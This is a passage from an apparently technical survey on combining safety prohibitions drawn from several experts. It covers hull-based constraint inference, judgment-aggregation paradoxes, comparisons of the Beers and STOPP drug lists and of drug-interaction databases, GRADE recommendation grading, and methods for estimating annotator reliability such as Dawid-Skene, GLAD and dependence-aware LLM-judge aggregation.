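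The machine may well copy the third driver on all of them. If the reward is a weighted sum of the same totals, the best point in a convex hull is always at a corner, and each corner is a demonstrator. If the reckless driver is the fastest and the new task rewards speed, the machine will drive like the reckless driver. Adding careful drivers doesn't help, because a new point can enlarge the hull but never shrink it. To save computation, the program also adds the demonstration furthest outside the current hull at each step, so it is likely to pick an extreme driver early.

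When the experts' limits differ, the strictest expert's standard makes all the others unsafe demonstrators. CoCoRL therefore behaves like the intersection rule for whole policies, and it also allows mixtures that no expert used.

Lindner and colleagues name the assumption that demonstrations are safe as a main limitation and leave unsafe ones to future work. One possible repair is to allow only policies that lie inside the hull no matter which one demonstrator is left out. If at most one demonstrator is unsafe, one of these smaller hulls contains only safe demonstrators, so any policy inside all of them is safe. With the three drivers above, the smaller hulls are the sides of a triangle and have no point in common, so no policy is allowed. With two totals, at least four drivers are needed to guarantee a common point. Lindner and colleagues also describe a more cautious hull that allows for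 uncertainty in each driver's averages, but it can also be empty when there are few trips per driver.

### When separate votes do not add up

The error rates above are for single actions, but a machine has to carry out whole plans. Suppose a route has three stages and three experts each forbid one of them.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | allows | forbids | allows | forbids |
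| Expert 2 | forbids | allows | allows | forbids |
| Expert 3 | allows | allows | forbids | forbids |
| Majority | allows | allows | allows | forbids |

A machine that follows the majority on each stage will take a route that every expert rejects. The intersection rule has the same problem, since no stage has three objectors. The union rule avoids it, because everyone accepts a route if they allow all of its stages.

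The pattern comes from *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002), which is about committees and courts. In one example, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. A majority accepts each point, yet all three reject the sacrifice because each doubts a different point.

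Separate votes can also produce a prohibition that nobody has a reason for. Suppose three doctors agree that drugs X and Y do not interact, so a patient may take both if each is safe alone. Dr D allows both drugs, Dr E forbids only Y, and Dr F forbids only X. The majority allows each drug on its own but forbids taking them together, because Drs E and F each object to one of the two. The combined rule therefore implies that X and Y interact, although all three doctors agree that they do not.

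Other methods share this defect with majority vote. List and Pettit prove that no method that treats all people alike, treats all questions alike and accepts any set of individually consistent opinions can always return a complete and consistent set of answers. The theorem applies whenever the questions include two separate claims and their combination, as they do with the two drugs.

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, work out which quotas avoid contradictions. If $k$ statements cannot all be true together, but any $k-1$ of them can, a consistent expert accepts at most $k-1$ of them, so $n$ experts cast at most $n(k-1)$ votes for them in total. The statements therefore cannot all pass if their quotas add up to more than $n(k-1)$. Dietrich and List prove that the quotas must meet this condition for every such set, or some pattern of votes will produce a contradiction.

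For the two drugs, the statements "X is allowed", "Y is allowed" and "both together are forbidden" cannot all be true. To ensure that a vote among three doctors never accepts all three statements, the quotas (the number of votes each statement needs) must add up to more than 6. Under majority vote they add up to exactly 6, so all three can be accepted. If the rule must also give an answer in every case, the only solution to the inequalities is the union rule, under which allowing takes all three votes and forbidding takes one.

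But a designer may also want the rule to leave at least one option open whenever each expert does. If three doctors each leave at least one of ten doses open, they cast at most 27 votes to forbid. Forbidding all ten doses must therefore take more than 27 votes, so the quota must be three votes per dose, which is the intersection rule. With two or more experts, no single quota for forbidding can meet both demands, so a designer who counts votes has to risk either plans that every expert rejects or an empty permitted set.

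List and Pettit report that majority vote gives consistent answers despite disagreement if we can line up an odd number of people so that, on each question, everyone who says yes stands to one side of everyone who says no. The majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. For patients with an arrhythmia, the three doctors line up as B, A, C, so the majority's range of 1 to 6 is the same as Dr A's. Across both groups of patients, no such line exists, and the majority's full rule, up to 8 without an arrhythmia and up to 6 with one, matches none of the doctors' rules. It may still be a good rule, but no single doctor's experience supports all of it.

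If the disagreement has no such order, the designer can take the votes one after another and let earlier results settle later questions. This prevents contradictions, but the result may depend on the order of the votes. With Drs D, E and F, voting on X and then on Y allows both drugs, so a patient may take them together. If they vote on the combination first, it is forbidden. Voting next on X then allows X and so rules out Y, while voting next on Y allows Y and rules out X. Dietrich and List show that such procedures are also open to strategic voting. Experts who answer written cases might exaggerate, though those who only leave records have little opportunity to vote strategically.

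A fixed order of priority at least makes the choice explicit. List and Pettit suggest voting only on the premises and deriving the rest. This works for the two drugs, where the doctors agree on how the answers are logically related. In the three-stage case, it would send the machine along a route that all the experts reject, so it is safer to vote on the complete plan.

The machine can also decline to answer. With five experts, the designer could require three votes to forbid an action and four to allow it, and refer the action to a person when exactly two forbid it. For the five experts with independent errors, this rule would refer about 7% of actions. The machine would miss 0.7% of dangers, as with a quota of 2, and forbid 0.9% of safe actions, as with majority vote. The rule also could not produce the phantom drug interaction, because if four experts allow X and four allow Y, at least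 three allow both, and at most two can object to the combination. This guarantee fails with three drugs, since as few as two experts might allow all three. List and Pettit warn that a group that acts only on broad agreement may get nothing done, so this rule needs someone available to take the referred cases.

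## What clinical guidelines show about combining prohibitions

The error rates calculated for the union, majority and intersection rules depend on assumed numbers, but researchers can also try the rules on real prohibitions from medicine. Expert panels publish lists of drugs that certain patients should avoid, and researchers can apply several lists to the same patients and count the results. The evidence in this section comes from these clinical guidelines, not from constraint inference.

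### Two lists of drugs for older patients to avoid

Older people often take many drugs at once, and age changes how the body handles them. The American geriatrician Mark Beers published the first list of drugs they should avoid in 1991, and the American Geriatrics Society now maintains it. The current edition, *American Geriatrics Society 2023 updated AGS Beers Criteria®*, covers drugs that older adults should typically avoid in most circumstances or when they have a particular disease. European specialists published a second list, STOPP (Screening Tool of Older Persons' Prescriptions), in 2008. Its companion, START, lists useful drugs that doctors tend to leave out. According to *The hidden risks of polypharmacy*, the 2023 version of STOPP and START contains 67% more recommendations than the previous one.

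Three studies provide data for comparing the union and intersection rules on real patients. *Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing and Potential Prescribing Omissions* (Brannigan, Hughes et al., 2024) applied the 2019 Beers list and the second version of STOPP to 798 people admitted to an Irish hospital. *Potentially Inappropriate Medication Use in Older Adults in Primary Care* (Paraschiv, Vasincu et al., 2026) applied Beers and the current STOPP to 100 patients of a Romanian family practice. *Potentially inappropriate medication use in older adult patients living with cancer* (Liu, Su et al., 2026) applied the 2023 editions of both to 484 patients in a Chinese hospital. It reports that Beers flagged 302 patients, STOPP flagged 204 and kappa was 0.459. It doesn't report how many patients both flagged, but only an overlap of 185 produces that kappa.

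| Patients with at least one flagged drug | Beers | STOPP | Both lists (intersection) | Either list (union) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish hospital, 798 patients | 90% | 70% | 66% | 93% |
| Romanian family practice, 100 patients | 62% | 73% | 59% | 76% |
| Chinese cancer ward, 484 patients | 62% | 42% | 38% | 66% |

In each group, the union rule flags only three or four percentage points more patients than the stricter list alone. One list seems to nearly contain the other, although the stricter list is Beers in Ireland and China and STOPP in Romania.

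That impression is misleading because the table counts patients, while a prohibition applies to a drug. *Comparison of Beers Criteria and STOPP/START* (Shrinidhi, Amarnath and colleagues, 2026) counted drugs. Its 140 patients in India took 523 drugs, of which STOPP flagged 61 and Beers 47. Both lists flagged only 10, and at least one flagged 98. If each list had picked the same number of drugs at random, about 5 or 6 would have been on both. Kappa was 0.093, compared with 0.618 for the Romanian patients.

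The patients differed too, but the unit of counting alone can produce a gap like this. Suppose every patient takes ten drugs and each list independently flags one drug in ten. Each list then flags 65% of patients and both flag 42%, even though both flag only 1% of drugs. Comparing rules inferred from demonstrations by whether both reject a whole trajectory creates the same problem, because two rules can reject the same trajectory because of different steps.

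The counts also depend on what we treat as a prohibition. The Beers list has a category of drugs to "use with caution", and 84% of the Irish patients took something in it, mostly diuretics or aspirin. Only 39% took a drug from the category to avoid in most older adults. A union rule that treated every caution as a ban would take aspirin away from more than half of these patients. STOPP might also have flagged more with fuller records. Brannigan and colleagues could apply only 48 of its 80 items because the records lacked details such as how long a patient had taken a drug or how severe the disease was.

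### Whether the prohibitions predict harm

An adverse drug reaction had caused or contributed to the admission of 361 of the Irish patients, and the other 437 were admitted for unrelated reasons. Brannigan and colleagues compared the two groups using an odds ratio, which would be 1 if flagged patients were no more likely than others to have had a reaction. After adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses and number of drugs, the ratio was 1.66 for Beers (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 2.77) and 1.07 for STOPP (0.79 to 1.45). Neither result was statistically significant, but this was a weak test of Beers because the list left only 83 patients unflagged.

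In *Association of potentially inappropriate medications with rehospitalisation and death within three months*, Muzzarelli, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) pooled earlier studies and found an odds ratio for returning to hospital of 1.84 for STOPP/START and 1.25 for Beers. Only the STOPP/START figure was significant. They found no significant link to death and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. When a study reported several odds ratios, they kept the highest, which pushes the pooled figures up. Some of the association may also reflect illness, because sicker patients take more drugs. In Paraschiv and colleagues' data, each extra drug raised the expected number of STOPP flags by about 10%.

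A Malaysian study, *Comparing Beers, STOPP and MALPIP criteria in detecting potentially inappropriate medications* (Chang, Chan and colleagues, 2024), is more discouraging. It followed 1,069 older outpatients for 18 months and added a third list, MALPIP, written by Malaysian experts. Beers flagged 548 patients, STOPP 395 and MALPIP 952. All three lists flagged the same 321 patients. The table shows how well each list identified the patients who later visited an emergency department.

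| List | Flagged, of those who had an emergency visit | Not flagged, of those who had none | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOPP | 35.3% | 62.5% | 97.8% |
| Beers | 54.1% | 49.7% | 103.8% |
| Malaysian list | 87.6% | 10.5% | 98.1% |

For all three lists, the two percentages add up to close to 100, as they would if patients were flagged at random, however many were flagged. Chang and colleagues report that patients flagged under STOPP had a higher risk of readmission, but their percentages imply that about 20% of flagged patients returned to hospital, compared with 27% of the rest. These results show that being flagged does little to predict what will happen to a patient. They don't show that the prohibitions are wrong, because emergency visits and readmissions have many causes besides drugs.

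Some single prohibitions were more strongly associated with drug reactions than whole lists were. One STOPP item warns against combining a blood thinner with an antiplatelet drug such as aspirin in patients with stable arterial disease. In the Irish data, patients whose prescriptions broke this rule had 2.96 times the odds of a drug reaction, without adjustment for other factors. A list can therefore contain a few prohibitions that matter and many that hardly do, which is a reason to combine rules item by item rather than accept or reject an expert's whole list.

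Chang and colleagues also ran a small test that comes closer to measuring false and missed prohibitions. Ten patients were taking 92 drugs, of which the lists flagged 36. Three geriatricians who were given the patients' records would have stopped 16 of the flagged drugs.

| List | Drugs flagged | Of these, drugs the geriatricians would stop | Share of the 16 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOPP | 6 | 5 (83%) | 31% |
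| Beers | 15 | 9 (60%) | 56% |
| Malaysian list | 36 | 16 (44%) | 100% |

The Malaysian list flagged everything the other two did, so its row also shows the result of the union rule. The union rule flags all 16 drugs, but also 20 that the geriatricians would keep. The intersection rule could flag at most 5 of the 16. This matches the pattern the earlier calculations predict, but the test is tiny, the geriatricians had helped to write the Malaysian list, and nobody asked them about drugs that all three lists allowed.

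None of these studies tested whether patients flagged by both lists fare worse than patients flagged by only one, so we can't use them to choose between the union and the intersection on the basis of harm.

### Drug-interaction databases

Hospitals and pharmacies use databases to check whether two drugs are dangerous together. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* (Coumau, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) compared the three main databases in Switzerland on six blood thinners. Its counts show what each rule for combining prohibitions would do.

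| | In any database (union) | In at least two (majority) | In all three (intersection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interactions | 2,496 | 901 | 330 |
| Rated high-risk | 275 | 79 | 12 |

The choice of rule changes the number of high-risk warnings by a factor of 23. The 263 warnings outside the intersection may still be correct. The databases grade severity on scales of four, five and six levels, which Coumau and colleagues had to translate into three. They matched one database's mark for combinations that nobody has described yet with another's "no action required", so missing information is treated as permission.

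Two drug databases can list the same interaction but rate its severity differently. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Potential drug-drug interaction risks of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors in outpatients*, checked 3,476 prescriptions that included a common type of antidepressant against two databases. Micromedex found 939 interactions and Lexi-Interact found 1,335, with 856 appearing in both. Xu and colleagues compared the severity ratings for 32 drug pairs listed in both databases, and only 5 matched. Micromedex gave the other 27 a higher rating than Lexi-Interact did.

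As with the two obstetricians, such one-sided disagreement suggests a difference in strictness. A hospital that issued warnings only for interactions rated "major" or worse would get 932 warnings from Micromedex and 130 from Lexi-Interact. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (2026) reports the same tendency for 107 interactions with blood thinners, of which Micromedex rated 65 as major, Drugs.com 24 and Lexicomp 17. A vote on which interactions are "major" would therefore partly reflect how strict each publisher is.

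### Warnings that a doctor can override

Combining lists by union can produce more warnings than anyone has time to read. Thomas and Nguyen (2020), in *Assessing Potentially Inappropriate Medications in Seniors*, examined 82,935 hospital admissions in Calgary and found an average of 3.55 STOPP flags and 2.74 Beers flags per patient, which they call an overwhelming workload. The union of the two lists would give between 3.55 and 6.29 flags per patient, depending on how often their flags overlap.

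Coumau and colleagues describe a common worry that doctors come to ignore all drug-interaction alerts because so many have little clinical relevance. They take this from earlier work and did not measure it. Xu and colleagues applied their databases to old prescriptions and had no data on which alerts doctors saw or overrode. Comparisons of this kind therefore don't provide an override rate or show that more warnings cause more overrides.

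To show that, researchers would have to change the number of warnings and keep everything else the same, which is hard to do in a working hospital. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes an emergency department that replaced its alert database with a cheaper one. The number of drugs with alerts about pregnancy, breastfeeding, age and sex fell from 1,820 to 732, but the department also lost its alerts about duplicate drugs and about drugs that are unsafe with a given disease. Any change in doctors' behavior could therefore be due to the kind of warning they now see rather than the number. The alerts also appeared as a line of text that did not interrupt the doctor, and ignoring such a line is weaker evidence of a decision than dismissing a pop-up.

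The answer affects which combining rule to choose. If the five experts again make independent errors and one action in ten is dangerous, 92% of warnings under majority vote concern a real danger, compared with 21% under the union rule. If doctors heed 90% of the majority's warnings, they avoid 85% of the dangers. To do equally well with the union rule, they would have to heed 85% of its warnings, although four out of five are false. A machine that enforces a prohibition on itself avoids this problem unless it refers doubtful actions to a person.

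### Why one class of drug has three limits

Three expert panels set different limits on proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid but may raise the risk of fractures and of a serious bowel infection when used long term. In Chang and colleagues' patients, STOPP flagged 71 prescriptions for these drugs, Beers 212 and the Malaysian list 252.

Local conditions explain some differences between the lists. The Malaysian list shares 54.7% of its content with STOPP and 38.5% with Beers, and Chang and colleagues attribute the differences largely to which drugs are available in each country. A Malaysian panel has little reason to warn against a drug that Malaysian doctors can't prescribe. But availability can't explain the figures for proton pump inhibitors, because all the patients attended the same four hospitals and all three lists cover these drugs.

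A more likely explanation is that the rules consider different amounts of information about the patient. Chang and colleagues suggest that the Malaysian list would raise fewer false alarms if, like STOPP, it considered the patient's other diseases and physical condition. The panels may also have read the evidence on fractures differently, or given different weight to relief from stomach acid. We cannot separate these causes using prescription counts. The cause matters because adding patient information to the stricter rule would not remove a difference in values.

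### How panels grade certainty and strength

Guideline panels often publish their reasoning along with the rule, and many use a system called GRADE for this. Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023) explain in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* that GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. Certainty, which has four levels from very low to high, is how much the panel trusts the evidence. Strength has two levels. A strong recommendation means the panel is confident that the benefits of following it outweigh the drawbacks, and a conditional one means the balance is uncertain.

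Strong recommendations usually rest on strong evidence, but GRADE recognises five situations in which a panel may make one on weak evidence, and three of these concern recommendations against a treatment. For example, low-quality evidence links combining blood thinners with antiplatelet drugs to serious bleeding in patients with long-standing arterial disease. The European Society of Cardiology strongly recommends against the combination because the benefit is uncertain and the harm could be catastrophic. The cost threshold for forbidding an action rests on the same reasoning.

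Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, checked how often panels go beyond these exceptions. By "discordant" they mean a strong recommendation based on low-quality evidence, not a conflict between two guidelines. They examined 1,434 recommendations from American cardiology guidelines and 1,094 from American oncology guidelines. Both organisations that issued the guidelines label each recommendation as based on either evidence or expert consensus. The table covers only the recommendations with low-quality evidence.

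| | Consensus | Evidence-based |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiology: strong despite weak evidence | 115 of 200 (58%) | 117 of 304 (38%) |
| Cardiology: strong and outside the five situations | 111 of 200 (56%) | 95 of 304 (31%) |
| Oncology: strong despite weak evidence | 92 of 292 (32%) | 30 of 112 (27%) |
| Oncology: strong and outside the five situations | 72 of 292 (25%) | 10 of 112 (9%) |

When panels relied on consensus, they were more likely to word a recommendation more firmly than GRADE would justify. This suggests that a designer shouldn't weight a prohibition by how firmly an expert states it. The result should be applied to prohibitions with caution, because only 52 of the 354 discordant recommendations were against a treatment.

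Chong and colleagues found a similar gap in Irish national guidelines, where 96 of 151 strong recommendations had evidence of low or very low certainty or no studies. Most of the 96 that had some evidence fitted one of the five situations, but none of the guidelines gave that as the reason. Anyone reconciling two of these guidelines would have to guess why each panel had made a strong recommendation.

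Grades could work better than a plain vote, since a designer could keep a well-supported prohibition that only one panel makes and drop a poorly supported one. But every panel has to publish grades, and of the three lists in the Malaysian study, only Beers included ratings of evidence and strength. A designer can label each inferred prohibition in a similar way, recording how strongly the demonstrations support it and how much harm would follow if it were missing.

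### From written rules to inferred ones

An inferred rule comes without such reasons. If a panel writes that a drug is unsafe because it causes falls, a reader can see that the prohibition doesn't apply to a patient confined to bed. Demonstrations show only that an expert never used the drug and what the expert did instead. According to the American Geriatrics Society's *AGS Releases New Beers Criteria® Alternatives List to Support Safer Prescribing* (2025), doctors can now look up safer treatments to replace selected drugs on the Beers list, which helps when several prohibitions together rule out the usual options.

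Written lists and demonstrations also differ in what their omissions imply. We assume that a written list allows everything it doesn't forbid, including drugs that the panel never considered, so its gaps tend to become missed prohibitions. Constraint inference may instead forbid whatever the expert never did, so gaps in demonstrations tend to become false prohibitions. The union rule helps with incomplete lists because each panel fills gaps that the others left. When the rules are inferred from sparse records, however, it adds up their false prohibitions.

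Another advantage of written rules is that readers can often trace where they came from. Liu, Su and colleagues also assessed their cancer patients with a Chinese list from 2024, which agreed much better with Beers (kappa 0.788) than with STOPP (0.448). The Chinese panel had followed the Beers method and consulted six international lists, so its agreement with Beers is not independent confirmation. Doctors who trained together may also agree because they learned from the same source, but a reader could not tell this from their treatment records.

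## Estimating each expert's reliability from agreement

A vote gives every expert the same weight, even if one misses half the dangers and another forbids things out of habit. A designer who knew each expert's error rates could work out how much weight to give each prohibition. These rates usually can't be measured directly, because nobody knows for certain which actions are dangerous, but statisticians can estimate them from how the experts agree and disagree. Most of this work concerns people who label pictures, texts or patient records, so applying it to prohibitions inferred from demonstrations is an extrapolation.

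### Two experts with known error rates

Suppose one action in ten is dangerous. Expert A forbids 95% of dangerous actions and 30% of safe ones, while expert B forbids 80% of dangerous actions and 5% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, 1,000 actions divide as follows.

| Who forbids the action | Dangerous actions | Safe actions | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 598.5 | 0.2% |
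| Only A | 19 | 256.5 | 6.9% |
| Only B | 4 | 31.5 | 11.3% |
| Both | 76 | 13.5 | 85% |

If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as a false prohibition, an action should be forbidden when its probability of being dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or 4.8%. An objection from either expert alone raises the probability above that threshold, so the union rule is best. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the intersection rule is best. If missing a danger is 10 times as bad, the threshold is 9.1%, and the best rule is to follow B and ignore A.

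A prohibition from B multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by 16 (0.80/0.05), while one from A multiplies them by only 3.2. A's permission is more informative than B's, because it cuts the odds to a fourteenth, compared with about a fifth for B's.

A single accuracy figure for each expert would hide this. A judges 72.5% of all actions correctly, and B 93.5%. A designer who used only those two figures would estimate a 2% chance of danger when A alone objects, and would allow the action even if a miss were 20 times as bad as a false prohibition. That would let through 19 of the 100 dangerous actions.

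### Estimating the rates when nobody knows the truth

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem for patient records, which contain errors even though nobody knows the true answers. If we knew the true answers, we could count each expert's errors, and if we knew the error rates, we could calculate the probable answers, as in the table above. Dawid and Skene start from a guess and alternate between the two calculations, using expectation-maximization, the same method MOCI uses to sort trajectories.

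Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if expert $j$ forbids action $i$ and 0 if the expert allows it. Expert $j$ forbids a share $d_j$ of dangerous actions and a share $f_j$ of safe ones, and $\pi$ is the share of all actions that are dangerous. The expectation step calculates the probability $\mu_i$ that action $i$ is dangerous:

$$\mu_i=\frac{\pi\,a_i}{\pi\,a_i+(1-\pi)\,b_i},\qquad a_i=\prod_j d_j^{\,y_{ij}}(1-d_j)^{1-y_{ij}},\qquad b_i=\prod_j f_j^{\,y_{ij}}(1-f_j)^{1-y_{ij}}$$

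The maximization step then recalculates the rates, counting each of the $N$ actions as partly dangerous and partly safe:

$$d_j=\frac{\sum_i\mu_i\,y_{ij}}{\sum_i\mu_i},\qquad f_j=\frac{\sum_i(1-\mu_i)\,y_{ij}}{\sum_i(1-\mu_i)},\qquad \pi=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\mu_i$$

*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) starts from the share of experts who say yes. The same starting point works for the three doctors' 20 combinations of dose and condition.

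| Who forbids the combination | Combinations | Starting probability of danger | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 0% | 2% |
| Only Dr A | 2 | 33% | 27% |
| Only Dr B | 3 | 33% | 17% |
| Only Dr C | 3 | 33% | 24% |
| Drs A and C | 2 | 67% | 83% |
| All three | 4 | 100% | 98% |

The starting probabilities add up to 8 expected dangers among the 20 combinations, so $\pi$ is 0.4. Dr B forbids the four unanimous combinations, which count as 4 dangers, and three others at 33% each, which together count as 1. That is 5 of the 8 expected dangers, so $d$ for Dr B is 62.5%. The same three combinations count as 2 of the 12 expected safe ones, so $f$ is 16.7%. For Dr A, $d$ is 75% and $f$ is 16.7%, and for Dr C they are 79% and 22%.

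With these rates, a lone objection from Dr B has a weight of 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.625 × 0.208 = 0.013 if the dose is dangerous and 0.6 × 0.833 × 0.167 × 0.778 = 0.065 if it is safe. The probability of danger is therefore 0.013/0.078, or 17%. It falls further than the others because Dr B never sides with one colleague against the other, while Drs A and C twice side with each other against Dr B.

If the rounds continue until nothing changes, every lone objection ends up at practically zero, and the program estimates that Drs A and C never miss a danger. These estimates are not believable, because the program has estimated seven numbers from only 20 entries, and Dr B's objections to doses 1, 2 and 3 are one opinion counted three times. Dr B is also probably guarding against a different harm from the one that worries Dr C, so a colleague's rule was unlikely to confirm that opinion.

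The method needs at least three experts to work without outside information. Two experts can produce four vote patterns, and the shares of those patterns give three independent equations for five unknowns: $\pi$ and two rates for each expert. Three experts give seven equations for seven unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method with only two annotators, both language models, and started the estimates from 400 human labels.

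Even with many experts, the votes would look the same if we swapped "dangerous" and "safe" and exchanged every expert's two rates. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that we must therefore assume in advance which label is which, for example by taking one named expert to be better than chance. This is usually a mild assumption for safety rules.

When the assumptions hold, estimating two rates is clearly better than voting. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three, five or seven annotators per item. Dawid and Skene's method was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority vote, while weighting each annotator's vote by a single reliability figure was barely better than not weighting it. The method's advantage over majority vote grew to 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed positives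 more often than they reported false ones. Experts who rarely notice a danger would make the same kind of error. However, the simulated annotators erred independently, which favours Dawid and Skene's method.

### Difficulty, strictness and special skills

Dawid and Skene's two rates apply to every case alike. Later methods relax this in different ways.

Raykar and colleagues wanted to train software to recognise cancer in medical images that several radiologists had labelled. They replaced the common $\pi$ with a probability that depends on each image's features, and learned it together with the radiologists' error rates. For safety rules, this would let the program classify situations that no expert has been in. A designer who already has reason to trust one expert can express that trust in a prior, which acts like a record of the expert's earlier correct and incorrect answers. Raykar and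 colleagues concede that some radiologists are better at particular kinds of lesion, which the model's two fixed rates for each radiologist cannot represent.

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added the difficulty of each case. In their model, GLAD, the probability that expert $j$ judges case $i$ correctly is

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_j\beta_i}}$$

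where $\alpha_j$ is the expert's ability and $\beta_i$ is how easy the case is. An expert with ability 2 is right 98% of the time on a case with $\beta=2$, 73% of the time on one with $\beta=0.5$, and half the time as $\beta$ approaches zero. An error on an easy case therefore lowers an expert's score more than an error on a hard one.

In a simulation, 50 people labelled 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Everyone labelled the easy images correctly, but good labellers got about 95% of the hard ones right and bad labellers about 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for majority vote. Internet workers also sorted 160 real photographs of smiles into genuine and polite. On these, GLAD agreed with two certified specialists 78% of the time, compared with 72% for majority vote.

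On the hardest cases, GLAD assumes that an expert is as likely to allow an action as to forbid it, but a careful expert who is in doubt will usually forbid it. Because GLAD gives each expert only one ability score, it treats this caution as a lack of skill.

Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, separate the two. In their model each person sees a blurred version of the evidence and says yes if it exceeds a personal threshold. The blur measures competence, and the threshold measures what is called strictness here. They calculate both from the two rates, using $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution:

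$$\text{discrimination}=\Phi^{-1}(d)-\Phi^{-1}(f),\qquad \text{threshold}=-\tfrac12\big(\Phi^{-1}(d)+\Phi^{-1}(f)\big)$$

Experts A and B from the first example have discrimination scores of 2.2 and 2.5, so they are almost equally good at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. Their thresholds are −0.56 and 0.40. A forbids actions on weaker evidence than B does, which explains most of the difference between them. A designer could ask which threshold better suits the consequences of each kind of error, instead of trusting one expert more than the other.

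Welinder and colleagues also allow for annotators with special skills, such as telling ducks from geese but not from grebes. With enough labels, their method can find groups of annotators, which they call schools of thought, who attend to different features. In their simulations, GLAD did worse than majority vote when annotators differed widely in strictness. The drug databases that rated the severity of the same interactions differently also differed in strictness, so a method that ignores it would be a poor choice for combining them.

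### Shared errors and the cautious minority

All these methods assume that the experts' errors are independent given the truth and, in GLAD, the difficulty. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains that this requires errors to come from pure mistakes or inattention, not from systematic biases about the content. Experts who share their school's blind spots violate this assumption.

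In a hypothetical set of 1,000 actions, 100 are dangerous. Four experts who trained together forbid the same 40 dangerous actions and nothing else. A fifth, who trained elsewhere, forbids all 100 dangerous actions and 9 of the 900 safe ones. The fifth expert is therefore alone in forbidding 69 actions, and is right about 60 of them (87%).

Dawid and Skene's method starts by giving these 69 actions a 20% probability of danger, because one in five experts objects to them. The probability falls to 0.4% after one round and is practically zero after a few more. The table compares the final estimates with the truth.

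| | Each of the four | The fifth expert |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers forbidden, true rate | 40% | 100% |
| Dangers forbidden, estimated rate | 100% | 100% |
| Safe actions forbidden, true rate | 0% | 1% |
| Safe actions forbidden, estimated rate | 0% | 7.2% |

The four experts who miss most of the dangers get a perfect score, and the only one who sees them all appears overcautious. More data of the same kind would not help, because the method measures only which experts agree with each other. Their agreement indicates reliability only if they agree for no reason other than being right.

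*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies the same problem with language models that judge texts. Models with similar training data tend to make the same mistakes. The paper's method adds a number for each pair of judges that represents how much the two agree for reasons other than the truth.

One of their examples has three judges. Judges 1 and 3 usually vote alike, and judge 2 usually differs from them. On one text, judges 2 and 3 vote yes and judge 1 votes no. Even with the right error rates for every judge, a calculation that assumes independence gives a 97% probability that yes is correct. The correct probability is 4%, because judges 1 and 3 split this way in only 2 of every 10,000 texts where yes is correct but in 48 of every 10,000 where no is correct. They also prove that, in some conditions,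 a method that assumes independence keeps making a fixed share of errors however many judges one adds, even if every judge is better than chance.

They then tested six language models on real data. In deciding whether online comments were toxic, their method was 79% accurate, against 72% for a weighted vote that assumes independence and 69% for a simple majority. In judging whether a passage answered a question, the figures were 90%, 82% and 80%. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of a group of human annotators called it toxic, so the first test measured how well the method predicts a human majority, and siding with a minority of annotators counted as an error even if they were correct.

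Balasubramanian and colleagues advise checking whether the judges' votes remain correlated after accounting for the estimated truth. This check is worth doing, but it would not reveal the error in the case of the five experts. All five object to the 40 actions that the method labels dangerous, and only the fifth ever objects to any of the 960 it labels safe, so the votes show no remaining correlation even though the method's answer is wrong.

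Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when they evaluate diagnostic tests without a definitive result to compare them with. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, errors can be dependent because two tests measure the same substance in the blood, or because all the tests work better on severe cases. To account for this, statisticians commonly add terms for tests that err together or include a hidden factor for each patient, as *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of studies on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that different models of dependence give substantially different error rates. It also reports that with ten tests or fewer it is typically very hard to tell from the data which model is right, and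 few groups of safety experts will have more than ten members.

Dependence between experts' errors does not justify treating one expert's rule as the truth. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, assuming independence biased the estimates when errors were dependent, but treating a single imperfect test as the standard was much worse.

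A designer can also use what is known about the experts, such as where they trained and whether they read each other's notes before deciding. *Lean Multiclass Crowdsourcing* (Van Horn, Branson and colleagues) models workers who can see earlier labels, which is much like reading a colleague's notes. *JABER* (2026) assigns probabilities to two explanations of agreement, that the label is correct and that the annotators share a bias, and updates them as new judgements arrive.

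### One truth or several

Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that each action is either dangerous or safe, so experts who disagree about it cannot all be right. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), a study of safety labels for AI systems, gives reasons to doubt this. In the study, several language models labeled examples from the BeaverTails safety dataset. Any two of them conflicted on 10% to 20% of the examples, even when they came from the same model family. Some of these conflicts may be errors, and others may come from different ideas of what "safe" means.

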